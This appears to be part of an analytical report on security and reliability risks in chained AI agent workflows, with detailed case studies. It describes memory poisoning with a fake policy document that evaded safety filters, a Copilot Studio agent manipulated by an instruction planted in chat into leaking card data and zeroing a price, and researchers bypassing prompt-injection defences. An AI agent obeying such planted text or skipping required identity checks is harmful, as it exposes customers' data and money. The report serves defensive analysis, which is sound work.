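| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The handoff checks clearly worked, but the comparison is unfair because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. The 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is probably due to chance. A company that held back every report its final check flagged would do much better than 58.4%, since the comparison program in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text.

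The handoff checks made the reports slightly less consistent because removing errors sometimes left gaps. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent dropped the wrong number without supplying the right one. The model that scored the reports did not have the correct figures, so it could penalise the gaps but could not reward the improved accuracy. The checks rejected a correct value only once, so false alarms were not the cause.

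### Why the formula predicts too few survivors

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for the share of errors that will survive a chain with checks. The three handoff checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors, so 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% escaped them. The formula multiplies the escape rates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the checks missed because an agent had rounded a number or written it in another format. But the escape rates already include every error that a check missed, so this cannot fully explain the gap.

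A better explanation is that the checks mostly caught the same errors. The formula treats the chain as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of passing the next check depends only on its current form. If that were true, the three checks together would have caught 89.4% of the errors. They caught 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone. All three used the same program, so an error it could not match at the first handoff was likely to get past the later checks too.

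So 23.1% of the errors passed every check, but only 16.2% survived, probably because the agents dropped some of the undetected errors by accident. If undetected errors survived at the same rate as errors in the unchecked chain, roughly 14% of all errors would survive (0.231 × 0.607). This estimate is closer to the measured 16.2% than the formula's 10.6% is, and the remaining gap could be errors that a check caught but the agents repeated anyway.

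The last check's low rate of 10.7% appears to be a share of all 346 errors, but only 24.6% of them were still in the text by then. If the errors it caught were among those, the check caught about 43% of what remained (10.7 ÷ 24.6). Singh and Pawar may therefore be wrong to conclude from this rate that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of the writer's prose. Their advice to put the first check as early as possible is still sound, because that check caught nearly all the errors that were caught.

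### Checks that don't have the answers

The handoff checks had a list of correct figures to compare against. Few companies would have such a list, and a company that did would have little need for the researcher agent. The 16.2% is therefore closer to the best result handoff checks could achieve than to what a business should expect.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests a more realistic check, in which a second run of an agent receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and checks it against the original data. The first answer can direct the second run to the right place, but it can also bias the result. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes a program that needs neither the source nor the correct answer. It checks that a handoff has the right form and that the final decision meets the requirements recorded in the handoff. Such a program could reject a refund above the recorded limit,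 but it would enforce the wrong limit if an earlier agent had recorded one.

The experiment has other limits. All the errors were numerical, and most were large. Singh and Pawar did not test errors below 5%, which may be common in practice and harder to catch. The handoff checks accepted any number within 2% of the correct one, so they would have missed the smallest errors. The agents worked in sequence, with no branches or loops. In a branching chain, two agents might receive the same false figure and appear to confirm it independently.

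Most of the models were also old by late 2026. Newer ones may do better, but *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) suggests that the broader problem of accumulating errors remains. In that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over long series of edits. The errors were few but severe, and they accumulated without warning.

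### When a chain removes errors

A longer chain does not always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked chains of two or three models about ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims with less factual support. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. As individual claims passed from one model to the next, 35.2% were corrected and only 7.3% became worse.

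Two differences from the financial chain probably explain this. Every model saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could start again instead of polishing the previous text. The questions also covered subjects that models know about from training. A model can use that knowledge to correct a false statement about photosynthesis, but it has none about a customer's order or last quarter's costs.

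The improvement came with a small drop in factual accuracy, which Jamshidi and colleagues measured separately. It fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models deleted or "corrected" true statements. Even so, the results suggest that giving later agents the original material can help, which is often easier for a company than building a check that has the right answers.

### How doubt disappears

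Laundering can begin before anyone makes a mistake. Suppose the furniture shop's summarising model cannot determine which of two order numbers a customer means. The workflow has only one field for the number, so the model enters the likelier one. The next model receives a number that looks the same as one the customer had stated clearly.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shaky decision becomes a tidy result, such as a completed form or a finished database query, which the next agent trusts too much because it is in the correct format. The paper mainly argues a position, and its experiments are small. But its point about format follows from how such links work, because a field with room only for an answer cannot carry doubt to the next step.

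A model may leave out doubts about a claim even when they are written down. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that ordinary summaries lost a claim's "unverified" status 10% to 13% of the time, and that notes compressed for an agent's memory lost it 36% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed statements that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted through a chain of five small models. Each model had to write a "verified summary" for the next, although none could verify anything. When the five models were different, only 31.3% of the final summaries still meant the same as the original statement. Others had added details, and 20.7% contradicted it. Much of the change happened at the fourth model, where the share with the original meaning fell from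 79.3% to 41.6%.

When each statement was passed along with its source and a note of whether evidence supported it, 95.7% of the final summaries kept their meaning. The models also received and returned these records in a structured format, which may have encouraged them to copy instead of rewriting. Cao and Dou did not test the format and the added information separately. Their method does not add evidence for an unsupported statement, but it lets the next agent, or a person, see that nobody has confirmed it.

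### A planted rule that looks like company policy

An attacker can also exploit this loss of origin. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that prepared business reports, each searching a shared memory of documents before writing. The attacker could upload a document to this memory but had no access to the models or their instructions. The document looked like a company policy and required reports to include information that data protection rules prohibited, such as a customer's identification number.

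The text crossed a trust boundary when it entered the store. The store did not record which documents came from outside, so the agents treated the planted rule like a genuine policy. They followed it in later sessions without further action by the attacker. Ahad and colleagues call this a trust laundering chain. The system also saved the agents' reports in the store, where they could reinforce the rule. Labelling outside documents would help, but the label would be lost if an agent summarised the planted rule and saved the summary as an internal document.

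The planted documents worked on all five models tested, which were fairly small and freely available. The amount of harm is less certain. A text search found the prohibited identifier in about 19% of outputs, but the rate was 88% under a measure that included another model's judgement. The researchers say the search missed reports that conveyed the identifier without naming it. If the judging model flagged some reports that did not do this, the true rate is below 88%.

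They also report that four safety filters detected nothing, but this is true of only two, including one trained to recognise poisoned memory. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports, and one of them also flagged 14% of the documents on upload. Of the 70 planted documents, 54 passed all four filters at every stage and had a measurable effect. That is still a serious weakness. The filters probably missed these documents because the planted text reads like ordinary business writing, as in the ServiceNow test.

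### Can an audit of the model find the cause?

When the reports begin to reveal customer numbers, the company has to work out whether the model is misaligned, meaning that training left it with tendencies its developers did not intend, or is correctly following a false rule. Ahad and colleagues warn that a company will blame the model and retrain it, leaving the rule in the store to cause the same problem again.

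They claim to prove that an audit of the model cannot distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. By their theorem, any record of sessions from a system with a poisoned memory could also have come from a misaligned model with a clean memory. For the proof, they imagine replacing the planted rule with harmless text that the agents retrieve just as often, and giving the model a built-in tendency to reveal customer numbers at the same rate. They argue that the two sets of logs would then match.

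The proof does not establish this. Its definition of the logs includes the documents that the agents retrieved, so one set would contain a rule about customer numbers and the other would contain harmless text. The proof's reason for ignoring this difference is that the rule looks legitimate and passed the filters. That explains why an investigator might overlook the rule, but it does not make the logs identical.

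The experiments also provide evidence against the claim. One model recorded its reasoning, which in 59 of 65 cases cited the planted document as the authority for including the identifier. An investigator who read it would know which document to examine. The researchers also say the attribution system blamed the model in all 64 cases they analysed, but only one of the three methods they tried did so. Another blamed the memory in half the cases and the model in the other half, and the third classed every case as ambiguous.

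Running the same model with a memory known to be clean can separate the two explanations. The fault is probably in the model if it still reveals customer numbers, and in the memory if it stops. Ahad and colleagues used a version of this test, removing stored documents one at a time and rerunning the system. It identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases where they could reproduce the harm, and it raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. In the three failures, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, apparently because it had picked up the pattern from medical language in earlier reports.

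The theorem is therefore too strong, but the warning behind it is reasonable. An investigator who sees only the final reports and the filters' verdicts could easily blame the model wrongly. It is unclear whether companies have made this mistake. The researchers say that 31 organisations are caught in a cycle of retraining, but elsewhere they describe the same 31 as companies that poisoned the memories of AI assistants, which would make them the attackers.

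Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe by itself. Testing each model separately therefore doesn't show that the whole system is safe, so safety tests need to cover models together as well.

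## Zapier, n8n and Copilot Studio: what no-code platforms add to the risk

Many companies chain their models together on a no-code platform, and the platform adds its own risks. Suppose the furniture shop extends its workflow to take payments and book deliveries. The platform now holds keys to the shop's mailbox, customer database, payment service and courier. Someone who takes over the shop's account on the platform can use all four without breaking into any of them.

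The largest platforms hold such keys for many customers. Zapier has millions of users and connects to more than 8,000 applications, according to CyberScoop's *Zapier fixes bug chain that researchers say risked widespread account takeover*. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (2025) describes the same arrangement, known as account linking, in workflow platforms, virtual assistants and smart homes.

A connected service is unlikely to spot an intruder. When the courier receives a valid key from the platform, it cannot tell whether the shop's owner, the workflow or a thief asked for the delivery. The shop may not notice either, because the workflow runs unattended. In Trail of Bits' image test, Zapier's automatic approval of tool calls left the user no chance to stop the theft.

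The people who build these workflows may also have no security training. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) points out that any employee can use Microsoft's no-code tool to build an agent that reads and changes business records. Someone in accounts can connect a customer database to a chatbot in an afternoon, and the company's security team may never hear of it.

### From a free Zapier account to every customer's browser

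In February 2026, the security company Token Security told Zapier about a serious problem in Zapier's own systems. Token Security's *Zapocalypse* (2026) describes how someone with only a free account could have gained the power to change code that runs in the browser of every logged-in customer. The route had five steps:

1. Zapier lets customers add small programs to their workflows and runs them in a sandbox. The researchers got out of the sandbox.
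2. They recovered temporary keys that Zapier's software had tried to delete.
3. The keys gave them the permissions of a role named "allow_nothing_role". Despite its name, the role could read 1,111 of Zapier's container images, which are packaged copies of software ready to run.
4. One image contained a key for publishing Zapier's code packages. The key worked for every package that Zapier maintained, and it bypassed two-factor authentication.
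5. One of those packages loads whenever a customer logs in to Zapier's website. An attacker could have published an altered version and used it to act as the customer.

The researchers completed the first four steps and deliberately stopped before the fifth. The fifth step is the harm that the first four made possible, though CyberScoop counts it as a weakness too. It would also have required Zapier's developers to include the altered package in a new release of the website.

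Fixing any of the four weaknesses would have blocked this attack. Escaping the sandbox would have achieved little without usable keys, and the keys would have been useless if the role had really allowed nothing. Access to the images let the researchers read Zapier's software but not change it. The publishing key alone could have done the damage, but it was kept in a store that outsiders were not supposed to reach.

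The temporary keys also worked from the researchers' own computer, outside Zapier's network. Token Security says Zapier would have caught the attack as soon as the researchers tried to read the images if it had restricted where the keys worked or raised an alert when someone used them elsewhere.

Yair Balilti, who led the research, told Help Net Security (*Zapier exploit chain shows how known anti-patterns compose into critical risk*) that a different team owns each system in such a chain, and "each can look at its own piece and reasonably conclude it's fine". This is a little generous to the teams, because Token Security describes every link as a known bad practice, and a careful reviewer could have objected to the publishing key without knowing about the sandbox. The case is therefore closer to ServiceNow's impersonation flaw, where a defective part became much more dangerous in combination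 with others, than to the furniture shop, where every part was acceptable.

The attack did not require an AI model to make a mistake or a customer to build a workflow badly, so a company could not have protected itself by carefully checking all its workflows.

### Using the keys without seeing them

The OAuth tokens for customers' connected applications would have stayed on Zapier's servers, so an attacker in a customer's browser could not have copied the token for that customer's mailbox and used it elsewhere.

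Even without a copy, the attacker could have acted as the customer and used Zapier to send emails, move files or retrieve customer records through connections the customer had already approved. Zapier would have become a confused deputy, sending the connected services requests that looked like the customer's own.

Keeping the tokens on the server would still have limited the damage, because an attacker locked out of Zapier would have had no tokens to use elsewhere. Any workflow they had created might have kept running, though. The researchers suggested that organisations with sensitive data check their logs for automations they did not create and consider renewing their most sensitive connections.

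The researchers also found a working key to the Zapier account of the chief technology officer of another AI company, whose software Zapier used internally. They used it to send an email from the executive's Gmail account to a mailbox they controlled. They say they otherwise used the key only to list the available tools.

Zapier received the report on 12 February, and by 16 February it had revoked the publishing key and narrowed the role's permissions. It confirmed the repair on 5 March and paid the researchers $3,000, the most its reward programme allowed. Token Security (2026), which sells security for AI agents, announced the research on 28 May and presented it at a conference on 1 June.

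Zapier reported no evidence that anyone else had used the chain. But the publishing key had existed since November 2025, so an intruder could have had up to three months to find it. Balilti said that only Zapier's logs could show whether anyone had. His team had no access to them, so the assurance rests on Zapier's own investigation. Zapier did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

Attackers had already tampered with some of Zapier's packages. Zapier discovered this on 24 November 2025, withdrew or flagged the altered versions the same day, and said it had no indication of data loss. Token Security's account does not connect this incident to the key it found, but the incident makes the untested fifth step more plausible.

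### n8n: a fix that customers had to install

Zapier could protect all its customers by repairing its own systems. This was harder for n8n, an open-source workflow platform, because many companies run it on their own servers. n8n can upgrade the installations it hosts, but other customers have to install each fix themselves.

In January 2026, n8n (2026) announced a flaw that could let someone without an account read files on a customer's server. It affected only servers running a workflow that started with a web form and ended by returning a file, which is an ordinary way for a business to let people request a document. The flaw arose because n8n did not properly check what the form received.

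n8n had released the fix on 18 November 2025 without mentioning the flaw. It said it wanted to give customers time to update before attackers learned what to look for. The delay may have protected those who updated routinely, but others had no warning that this update was urgent.

Many users had not installed the update when the news came out. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, had found more than 105,000 vulnerable installations out of more than 230,000. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* later gave a figure of almost 60,000. Both figures probably include servers that ran an old version but didn't have the kind of form that made this attack possible, so fewer may have been open to it.

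A second flaw affected the short formulas that builders use to adjust data between steps. According to *CVE-2025-68613* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, n8n did not isolate these formulas well enough from the rest of the server. Someone with an account could use them to run any code that n8n had permission to run.

According to n8n, the form flaw let a stranger read files, while the formula flaw required a login. But on 12 January, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) warned that a public demonstration had combined the two flaws. An attacker without an account could use the form flaw to extract sensitive data and the formula flaw to take control of the server.

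On 11 March, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added n8n's formula flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and set a deadline of 25 March for action. The database entry links to a February report by the internet company Akamai about malware called Zerobot that targets n8n. CISA gave no details of the attacks, as heise online's *n8n* noted, so the number of victims is unknown. Its listing concerns the formula flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8, and is not evidence that anyone exploited the form flaw, which scored 10.

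The first update did not fully protect n8n users. n8n's *Security Advisory* describes more ways to exploit the formula system, discovered after the first fix. In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25052* (2026) recorded another flaw that let anyone with permission to edit workflows take over any account on the same installation. A later customer notice from n8n listed seven more flaws, four of them critical.

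n8n advised customers who could not yet update to let only fully trusted people edit workflows. This is sensible but awkward for a product meant to let many people build their own automations. Similar platforms have also been attacked. In September, attackers probed for credentials through Langflow, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026). By early November, attackers had exploited a critical flaw in Node-RED, according to Arghire's *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks* (2026).

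### An ordinary bug with many keys behind it

The n8n flaws were ordinary software bugs. Programmers were failing to check form data and isolate untrusted code long before language models existed. The same bug on a server that only displayed the furniture shop's opening hours would have given an attacker little worth stealing.

An n8n server can hold the credentials for every service its owner has connected. Researchers at the security company Cyera warned that an attacker could obtain credentials for services such as Salesforce, Amazon's cloud platform and OpenAI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One bug in n8n could therefore expose customer records at Salesforce, even if Salesforce's own software had no flaw.

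A flaw's severity score reflects little of this wider damage. Two companies running the same faulty version of n8n see the same score, even if one has connected only a newsletter and the other has connected its payment system and customer database. The second company has far more reason to fix the flaw quickly, but it can recognize this only if it knows what its staff have connected.

Installing the fix also doesn't disable keys that an attacker has already copied. Those keep working until they expire or the company cancels them at each connected service. Attackers have used keys stolen from one connected supplier to break into its customers' systems. An n8n break-in could be worse in this respect than the attack on Zapier would have been, because the attacker might steal the keys themselves.

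### A travel agent that gave away a trip

The makers of Zapier and n8n left weaknesses in their platforms, but a builder can also create one on a platform that works as designed. Tenable showed this in December 2025 with a travel-booking agent its researchers built in Copilot Studio. They stored invented customers and card numbers in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and lists, then tried to misuse the agent through its chat window.

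Tenable had given the agent restrictive instructions. SecurityBrief reports that the agent was supposed to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking. Its permissions allowed much more than its instructions did:

| What the builder intended | What the permissions allowed | What Tenable obtained |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sees one reservation at a time | The agent could look up any reservation, as often as it liked | Other customers' bookings and card details |
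| A customer changes dates or the number of guests | The agent could also change the price | A trip priced at $0 instead of $1,000 |

To limit what customers could see, Tenable had chosen a SharePoint action that retrieves one record rather than several. The action's name was misleading, because when the researchers asked for several reservations, the agent repeated the action and returned all the results in one message.

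Even if the lookup had really been limited to one record, customers would not have been protected, because it needed only a reservation number and anyone who guessed one could have seen a stranger's booking. The instruction to verify identity was meant to prevent this, but the model did not reliably follow it. Tenable says a plain request was enough to get the records.

The free trip had a similar cause. The agent had permission to update bookings because customers needed to edit them, but that permission covered every field in the record, including the price. The researchers planted an instruction in the chat that got the agent to change the price the same way it would change a travel date.

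In both cases, text from a customer crossed a trust boundary and reached an agent that could access everyone's bookings. ServiceNow's agents at least had only the permissions of the person using them, but the travel agent had the same wide access for every customer, and its tools didn't check which reservations belonged to the person in the chat.

Tenable, which sells a product for securing AI systems, designed both the agent and the attack. It did not test a real travel company's agent or publish a success rate, so its result shows only that the mistake is possible. Still, it is easy to imagine a builder making it, because they could reasonably expect "get item" to return one item, and someone testing the agent with their own booking would see it work.

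Tenable's account includes no response from Microsoft, which does not appear to have commented publicly. Tenable told customers to map what each agent can reach, move sensitive data elsewhere, and restrict editing to the fields the job requires. It did not present the result as a bug in Copilot Studio. Microsoft has a stronger defence than ServiceNow had over agent discovery, because here the builder chose the actions that caused the harm. But Microsoft offers the tool to people who may not know that permission to edit a booking includes permission to edit its price.

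### Agents that nobody has reviewed

Security specialists raised this concern years before the Copilot Studio test. In 2022, after Zapier fixed an earlier flaw in the feature that runs customers' code, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity warned that "No-Code development is still development". He argued that what customers build on Zapier matters more for security than the platform itself. The 2026 flaws at Zapier and n8n cast doubt on that argument, since careful building would not have prevented them. But his warning applies to the travel agent, whose builder had to decide who could see card numbers and who could set prices.

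There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many such agents companies run without a security review. Shadowserver counted the 230,000 n8n installations it could find on the internet, but its count doesn't show how many workflows each one runs or whether anyone has checked them. A survey would miss the agents that managers don't know about. Companies that sell protection, such as Tenable, Token Security and Zenity, have a commercial interest in high estimates.

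A review doesn't have to take much technical skill. Before the travel agent went live, someone could have asked whose bookings it could open and which fields it could change, then tried to open another customer's booking.

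## Vercel, Salesloft Drift and Binance: break-ins that passed through a connected AI tool

A company can review every agent its staff have built and still be exposed through a supplier. Suppose the furniture shop connects its customer database to an AI tool that drafts sales emails. An intruder who breaks into the tool's supplier and copies the shop's OAuth token gets the access the shop gave the supplier.

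Attackers used a connected AI tool to break into customers of Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, in 2025 and Vercel, a company that hosts websites, in 2026. A later break-in at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance passed through an AI tool that Binance ran itself. The accounts of these cases describe stolen keys and infected computers, not models obeying planted instructions, which raises the question of whether AI mattered in any of them.

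### A sales chatbot with keys to hundreds of companies

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and each connection gave Drift a token for that company's Salesforce account.

*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's client alert, says Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025. The intruders stole the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications.

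*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the attack (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), states that the attackers then exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August at the latest until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

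If the attackers took the tokens by the end of June, they had working access for at least five weeks before anyone saw them use it. They also had refresh tokens, which let a program get a new key when the old one expires. Refresh tokens save customers from logging in repeatedly, but a thief can also use them to keep access.

Larsen and colleagues say the thefts did not result from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce answered requests that came with valid keys. The attackers had Drift's keys and did not need to trick it into doing anything, so Drift was not a confused deputy. Making the chatbot better at resisting planted instructions would not have protected any customers.

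Larsen and colleagues at Google judge that the attackers mainly wanted credentials rather than the customer records themselves, because they searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud platform. Support records can easily contain these, since a customer who cannot log in may paste a password into a request for help. A token for one service could therefore give the attackers access to another that had never been connected to Drift. Some affected companies thought the attackers wanted contact details and support information for use in later attacks, which is compatible with Google's view.

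It took days to find out how far the access reached. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August but said little more until Google's report came out on 26 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. At that point, Salesloft said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts. It told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

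Each email token gave access only to an account that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the attackers could not use it to read the rest of the company's mail.

The thefts happened because hundreds of companies had given one supplier lasting access to their customer data, and the supplier lost control of the access tokens. They almost certainly did not need AI. Nothing in Google's account depends on Drift's ability to hold a conversation, and a newsletter tool with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. The case drew attention as an AI incident mainly because Drift was labelled an AI tool.

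### From an AI office suite to Vercel's customers

Drift's customers had chosen to connect Drift, but Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, the small AI company through which an intruder reached Vercel in 2026. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains that at least one Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for the company's AI Office Suite, a consumer product launched in June 2025, and had granted "Allow All" permissions. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and one feature let them act in the user's other applications.

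The accounts of Context.ai, Vercel (2026) and the security company Trend Micro together give this sequence:

1. In about February 2026, malware infected Context.ai.
2. An intruder entered Context.ai's cloud servers and probably copied the OAuth tokens of some of the suite's users.
3. The intruder apparently used one of these tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, and took over the employee's Google account.
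4. The Google account gave the intruder access to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to Vercel's internal systems.
5. Inside those systems, the intruder found and decrypted settings that belonged to some of Vercel's customers.

A token normally lets a program act within an account without giving it full control of that account. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai explains how the intruder got from a token to full control.

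Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the case a double supply chain attack, because the intruder went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and then through Vercel to reach its customers. If the furniture shop's website ran on Vercel, the intruder could have obtained the password to the shop's order database because a Vercel employee had tried a slide-making tool. The shop's owner might never have heard of Context.ai, and a review of the shop's own workflow would not have revealed Vercel's connection to it.

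### Settings that nobody had marked as sensitive

Environment variables are settings that a website's software reads when it runs, and they often hold passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The intruder got variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, which Vercel's systems could still turn back into readable text.

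Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive" because of how it stored them, so a variable with that label could still be damaging if stolen. Vercel advised customers to treat passwords, keys and database credentials not marked as sensitive as potentially exposed, and to replace them first. It also warned that deleting a project, or even a whole account, was not enough, since a stolen key could still work elsewhere. Vercel has since said it is introducing stronger defaults for these settings. That is probably the right response, because customers can forget to switch on an optional protection.

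Vercel first reported that the intruder had compromised the variables of a limited subset of customers, then found a few more affected accounts. It did not publish a total. Outside Vercel, the theft at Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Vercel and several partners found no sign that anyone had tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

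### Who could have blocked the path to Vercel

Context.ai detected and stopped the intrusion into its servers in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, identified and warned one affected customer, and shut down the office suite. It did not learn until April that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. It learned this partly from information Vercel provided.

Shutting down the servers would not by itself have cancelled a token that someone had already copied, just as updating n8n does not cancel stolen keys. Somebody who knows the token is at risk has to revoke it. Vercel was badly placed to know because it wasn't a Context.ai customer, so it would not have appeared on a list of corporate customers to warn. Its security team also may not have known that the employee used the product.

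The two companies emphasise different failures. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access to the company's Workspace. In its bulletin, Vercel mentions neither those settings nor the "Allow All" grant. It describes the attacker as highly sophisticated, citing their speed and detailed knowledge of its product. The attacker may well have shown that sophistication inside Vercel, but got that far by using a permission an employee had granted.

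Context.ai's criticism is a good one, though it is also convenient for a company that had just lost its users' tokens. Vercel could not have secured Context.ai's servers, but it could have required an administrator's approval before staff connected outside applications to their work accounts. An administrator could then have refused the connection without knowing anything about Context.ai's security.

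No model had to make a mistake for this attack to work. The result would have been the same if the employee had given a calendar application the same permissions and its maker had lost the token. But AI may have made the employee more likely to grant them. A request to read all the user's files would look odd from a calendar application, but less so from an agent that is supposed to do whatever the user asks, because the user cannot say in advance whether it will need mail, files or calendar. This is a plausible explanation for why the employee chose "Allow All", but neither company gives the reason.

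### Three engineers' computers at Binance

Thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Within hours, Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, suggested that the theft might involve one engineer's compromised laptop. By 3 November, Binance had traced the attack back to June and found that it passed through the computers of three engineers, whom it called A, B and C. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's report at length.

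| Date | What the attackers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Used a search advertisement to get Engineer A to download a tampered program | Knowledge of who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency |
| September | Posed as an employer and gave Engineer B a malicious "assignment" to download | Control of B's work computer |
| 20 October | Used an internal AI tool from B's computer | Control of the computers of A and C, who both worked on wallets |
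| 29 October | Used C's computer and credentials stolen from A to start the theft | About $6.3 billion |

Binance had noticed the June infection, replaced A's computer and changed the credentials on it. The attackers lost their access but still knew what they had learned about the wallet team. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) adds that A had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool. It was incidental at that stage that the program was an AI tool, since attackers can advertise a tampered version of any popular program.

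The AI tool mattered more on 20 October. Only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to wallets, according to a person familiar with the attack, quoted in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The attackers controlled B's computer but needed the wallet team's access, which the tool helped them get. On A's computer, they found a token that let them deploy software on Binance's systems, and they used it nine days later.

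The attackers then moved funds much faster than Binance responded. Five wallets sent them 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this could not stop every unauthorised transfer. It also had to work out new procedures for cancelling the permissions the attackers had set up. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, less than half the total, and Binance said it would repay its customers.

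### What remains unclear about Binance's AI tool

Muncaster and The Straits Times both report that the attackers used the tool to reach the other two computers. Neither explains what the tool was for, who was allowed to use it, or how someone at B's computer could use it to control a colleague's. Binance said it would withhold some technical details so that other attackers could not use them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026). The company called the report a first account and promised an independent review. Caution was reasonable five days after the theft, but other companies with internal AI tools would need the missing details most.

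Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. This wording fits at least two explanations, but it suggests that the attackers had tampered with the tool. If so, the tool may have worked like any other program that many employees share, and the attack might have succeeded just as well if the tool had contained no model.

But Binance also said that the attackers accessed the tool through B's computer, which could mean that they used it as B would have. In that case, an agent might have acted on the other computers with authority that B did not have. That would make it a confused deputy, like ServiceNow's record-management agent, and the attack would have depended on the model carrying out the request. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had too much access but does not show whether a model made any of the decisions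 in the attack.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued that the only new element in the attack was the victim's AI tool, not the attacker's AI. He said none of the other steps required a model. They were a tampered program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

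Segal is right that the other steps were familiar. Security experts and government officials had warned about fake job interviews for years, and Binance said it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. But he had no more information about the tool than anyone else outside Binance, and the tool's novelty doesn't show that the attack needed it. Software that a company uses to manage its employees' laptops can also reach many computers at once, and an attacker who took it over could move from one engineer's computer to another's in much the same way.

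Segal also called this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That is true only of tools a company runs itself, since the Drift and Vercel cases had already raised the question for tools that suppliers run.

Segal's practical advice, which had little to do with AI, was that engineers should run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer they can delete afterwards) and never on a work computer. Doing this in September would probably have kept the attackers off B's computer and so stopped them from reaching the AI tool from there. Segal also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish staff who report such a mistake, because an employee who has been interviewing elsewhere has a reason to keep quiet. He said he did not know whether this had happened at Binance.

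## Designs that limit what a compromised step can do

Some designs for chained workflows assume that planted text will eventually fool one of the models, and they restrict what that model can then do. Similarly, a disposable virtual machine limits what a malicious file can reach, even if the engineer who opens the file doesn't recognise it as malicious.

*New prompt injection papers* (2025), a newsletter by the software developer Simon Willison, describes how 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop nearly every attack. By repeatedly adjusting their attacks, the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Human attackers in a prize competition beat all 12.

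### Never all three at once

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave that name to the three capabilities that let a stranger steal a record from the furniture shop: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison advises never combining them. The third is easy to overlook, because a tool that loads an image from the web or shows the user a link can also send data to an attacker. Vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking that route in their own product, but they can't do this for someone who connects tools from several companies.

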